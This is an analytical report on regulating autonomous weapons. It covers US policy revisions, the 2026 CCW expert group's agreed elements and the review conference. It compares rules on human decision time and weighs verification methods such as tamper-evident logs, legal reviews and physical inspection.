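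On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. Trump also ordered annual reviews, which, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon could use these reviews to tighten the rules quickly, for example after an accident, or to loosen them.

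The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify how soon they must be able to act, so a supervisor who can switch a weapon off only after its first mistaken strike could arguably still take corrective action.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the existing directive ensures weapons have geographical limits and allow for termination. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through the review.

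The Pentagon sets time limits for its own reviewers. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement about anti-drone weapons, which says that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. Officials must treat delays as "an operational risk". These limits set a maximum time for approving equipment, not strikes, whereas a rule to protect human judgement would need to set a minimum.

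### What 128 states agreed in September 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their group of governmental experts spent three years writing "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The group adopted them on 4 September, its chair told a later meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). The elements are not binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, in The Straits Times).

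In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the agreed definition. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A supervised weapon fits this definition because it fires unless its supervisor stops it.

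The agreed definition refers to loss of life, but it probably still covers a gun that only shoots down missiles. The definition depends on what a weapon is capable of, and a gun that can destroy a missile can usually bring down an aircraft with people in it. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had much the same effect but said explicitly that a weapon still counts if a force can use it just to destroy objects.

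The final text of the negotiations retains human judgement and control but omits other safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Reuters reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

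On 3 September, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had earlier deleted a paragraph (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Some states rejected the word "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. A rule on tempo could run into the same problem, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack already binds many states.

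The table compares the ICRC's main demands with the experts' text and, where the final wording is less clear, with their drafts.

| Subject | What the ICRC wants | The experts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and control | The user judges every possible strike before activation | The final text says the law requires human judgement and control |
| Duration and area | Limits on both | The December 2025 draft covered both |
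| Number of engagements | Limits on the scale of use | The December 2025 draft covered this |
| Intervention and deactivation | Intervention in time where feasible, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback | The final text requires control, but states disagree about how much |
| Predictability | A ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | The July 2026 draft banned uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires; the final text dropped the word "predictability" |
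| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature | The December 2025 draft included this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not |
| Weapons that target people | A ban | The July 2026 draft had no such ban |

Some limits on duration and area probably survived. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the experts had already called for them in 2023, and in den Bosch said that one measure in his revised draft essentially followed the 2023 report's language. Human Rights Watch does not list these limits among the deletions. But a general call to limit duration leaves each government to decide whether nine hours, the time a Harpy can search, is too long.

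Timely intervention is harder to define. In August, the ICRC called the draft measures on human judgement and control essential but did not propose a separate rule on intervention. Türkiye then said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

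The ICRC would accept part of this, because it conceded in 2024 that the law does not necessarily demand direct control at all stages. The practical disagreement is about cases where designers could feasibly have given a supervisor enough time to stop a strike but did not. On the ICRC's reading, that may breach the duty to take precautions. A government that shares Türkiye's reading could say the supervisor exercised enough control when she activated the weapon.

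### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The ICRC also wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027.

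Early on 21 November, the parties agreed on something weaker. According to Anews, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and in 2028 they will recommend what legal form it should take. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that states would write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

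The United States and Russia oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Reuters reports that both prefer national guidelines. Diplomats quoted by the Greek news site InfoCom (2026) said that Russian objections over procedure had led to the cancellation of some formal conference sessions. InfoCom also names Israel as an opponent of binding rules but does not give its reasons.

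Support for a treaty grew during the autumn. In September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty at the November conference. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although the country is testing drones that select their own targets.

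In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. According to the ICRC, the resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are recommendations, and an instrument can be non-binding, so the states that backed this one may not all want a treaty. After the November conference, the ICRC said in a statement quoted by Anews that states "must find a way to deliver on the call".

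The new mandate makes a duty to let people intervene more likely than a minimum decision time. The experts are to work on applying existing law. That law sets no minimum time for a decision, so a rule requiring a certain number of seconds would be hard to present as an application of it. A duty to let people intervene is easier to defend because it follows from the existing duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack.

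Supporters could also take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a vote. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

### Four ways to write a rule

A limit on tempo could take several forms.

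| Rule | Example | Where it fits badly | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Ten minutes for each target | Missile defence and targets that soon disappear | Approval records |
| Cap on engagements | One strike every two minutes | Defence against mass attacks | A count of strikes |
| Duty to allow intervention | Enough warning for a trained crew to stop a strike | Jammed links and very short flights | Crew tests and records |
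| General standard of judgement | "Appropriate" human judgement | Cases where governments disagree about what is appropriate | An assessment of the whole attack |

A **minimum review time** is the simplest rule to write, but also the easiest to evade. If the rule requires ten minutes between a target appearing on an officer's screen and his approving it, he can open 30 targets together, wait ten minutes and approve them all, spending an average of 20 seconds on each, the same as the officer in Gaza. A limit on workload closes this loophole. An eight-hour shift has time for 48 ten-minute reviews, so the rule could also forbid an officer from approving more than 48 targets per shift.

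That combination would suit planned attacks on buildings. It would need an exception for emergencies, but commanders in a hurry may use it too often. Requiring them to record each exception and the reason for it would at least let their superiors see any overuse.

A **cap on engagements** also needs careful wording. If each weapon may strike once every two minutes, 50 weapons can still make 25 strikes a minute. A cap on the total for the whole group, or for all the weapons one person supervises, would prevent this. No cap would prevent the first mistaken strike.

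A **duty to allow intervention** comes closest to what the ICRC meant by human speed. Drafters could require that the time available to intervene exceed the time needed, and use tests to set the number of seconds. If 95% of crew responses in realistic trials take no more than 24 seconds, and the communication link adds 3 seconds, the weapon must give 27 seconds' warning before the last moment a person can stop it.

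If the operator can abort an attack until just before impact, a munition that dives at 50 metres per second has to report its choice of target from 1,350 metres away, and one that dives at 200 metres per second has to report it from 5.4 km. Unlike a speed limit, a rule of this kind lets designers choose whether to comply with a slower weapon, a better sensor or an extra circle before the dive.

The crew must also make the right decision in that time, so the trials have to include wrong targets. This takes more trials than one might expect. If a crew stops the mistaken strike in all of n trials, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

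(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 30 successful trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. A state could reasonably accept a higher failure rate for a weapon it uses only in an empty desert.

The ICRC's proposal requires timely intervention only "to the maximum extent feasible". A treaty would need a phrase like this to permit missile defence, but a government could also use it to excuse any weapon whose designers left out a radio to save money. The drafters could narrow the exception by requiring states to explain why no feasible design would have given a person enough time to intervene.

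A **general standard of judgement** covers every weapon and both timing problems. It also has the best chance of consensus, because governments can agree on the words while reading them differently. The same ambiguity makes it a weak limit on tempo. If an officer approves a strike after two seconds, governments can disagree about whether his judgement was appropriate, because the standard sets no numerical limit.

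The most promising combination for a treaty is a general standard of judgement and a duty to allow intervention where feasible. Review times and workload limits fit better in national rules, which armed forces can adjust after an exercise or an accident without renegotiating a treaty.

### Why software speed is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure a warship, but a weapon's decision speed may be a single number in its software. Engineers could demonstrate a drone that waits 30 seconds for an operator, then set the wait to zero after the inspectors leave, with no visible change to the drone.

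Crews also change these settings for good reasons. The US Navy sets the pause before an Aegis launch through rules that each ship's crew can update, so inspecting one destroyer would reveal little about the settings on another, or on the same ship a month later.

Watching an attack also does not show whether a person approved it. A drone that circles for a minute and then dives may have been waiting for a person's approval or for its software to reach a higher confidence level. An observer on the ground cannot tell which, because she does not know when the drone first detected the target or what appeared on an operator's screen.

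The definition agreed in September adds another difficulty because, as Sari explains, it covers loose networks in which one sensor finds the target, a different system validates it and a third attacks. The components may change from one strike to the next. A slow step in such a network can make it harder to notice that another step is fast. For example, each drone may wait a full minute for approval, but the software that fills the approval queue may already have discarded the evidence an officer would need to reject the strike.

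Even a state that complies may refuse an inspection. An enemy who learned that a ship's crew takes eight seconds to approve a shot could plan an attack that leaves the crew only seven. Inspectors who saw the software might also learn how to deceive the weapon's sensors.

### Logs, legal reviews and visible features

Logs could show how much time people had to decide during an attack. A useful log would record when the system detected the target, when it alerted a person, what it displayed, and when the person approved or stopped the strike. It would also record the weapon's mode and software version. Such a log could show whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide or less than ten seconds, or how long Israeli officers spent on each name from Lavender.

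A force that keeps its own logs could alter them, but hashes can make changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If every log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. The force could send the latest hash to a neutral body each day without revealing the log's contents. After a disputed strike, investigators could check whether the log they received matches the hash from that day.

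This method cannot show that the entries were true when the system made them, or that every weapon kept a log. A record that an officer looked at a target for 20 minutes does not show that he thought about it. If a jammed drone destroys itself in its attack, the log of its last seconds is lost unless somebody recovers the memory from the wreckage.

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36. This review could include the crew trials that a duty to allow intervention requires. It should be repeated, because software changes. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the experts' text places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous weapons. They call for continuous legal review of systems that have changed materially and stronger technical standards.

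An update that cuts a supervisor's warning from 30 seconds to 5 should count as a material change, even if the weapon becomes more accurate. The American target of ten days for reviewing anti-drone weapons may be enough for a lawyer to examine completed trials, but it would leave little time to run 300 new ones. Legal reviews mainly help states that want to comply. Governments conduct them internally, so rivals cannot read them and have little reason to trust them.

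Limits on physical features are easier for outsiders to check. Inspectors could measure a fuel tank, count the rounds in a magazine or look for a receiver that can accept an order to stop. Wreckage can provide similar evidence during a war, as when specialists found that later models of the Russian V2U had no modem.

Physical limits address outdated judgements better than they address fast strikes. A munition with fuel for 30 minutes cannot search for nine hours, whatever its software allows, but inspecting its fuel tank does not show whether it waits for approval before it dives. A ban on large fuel tanks would also affect drones that a person steers throughout a long flight, so armed forces would resist it.

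Requiring a receiver for stop commands on every autonomous weapon would be less restrictive. An inspector could confirm that the receiver is there and, in a demonstration, that a command stops the weapon. This would not prove that an operator in battle has enough time to send the command, but a weapon without a receiver would clearly break the rule.
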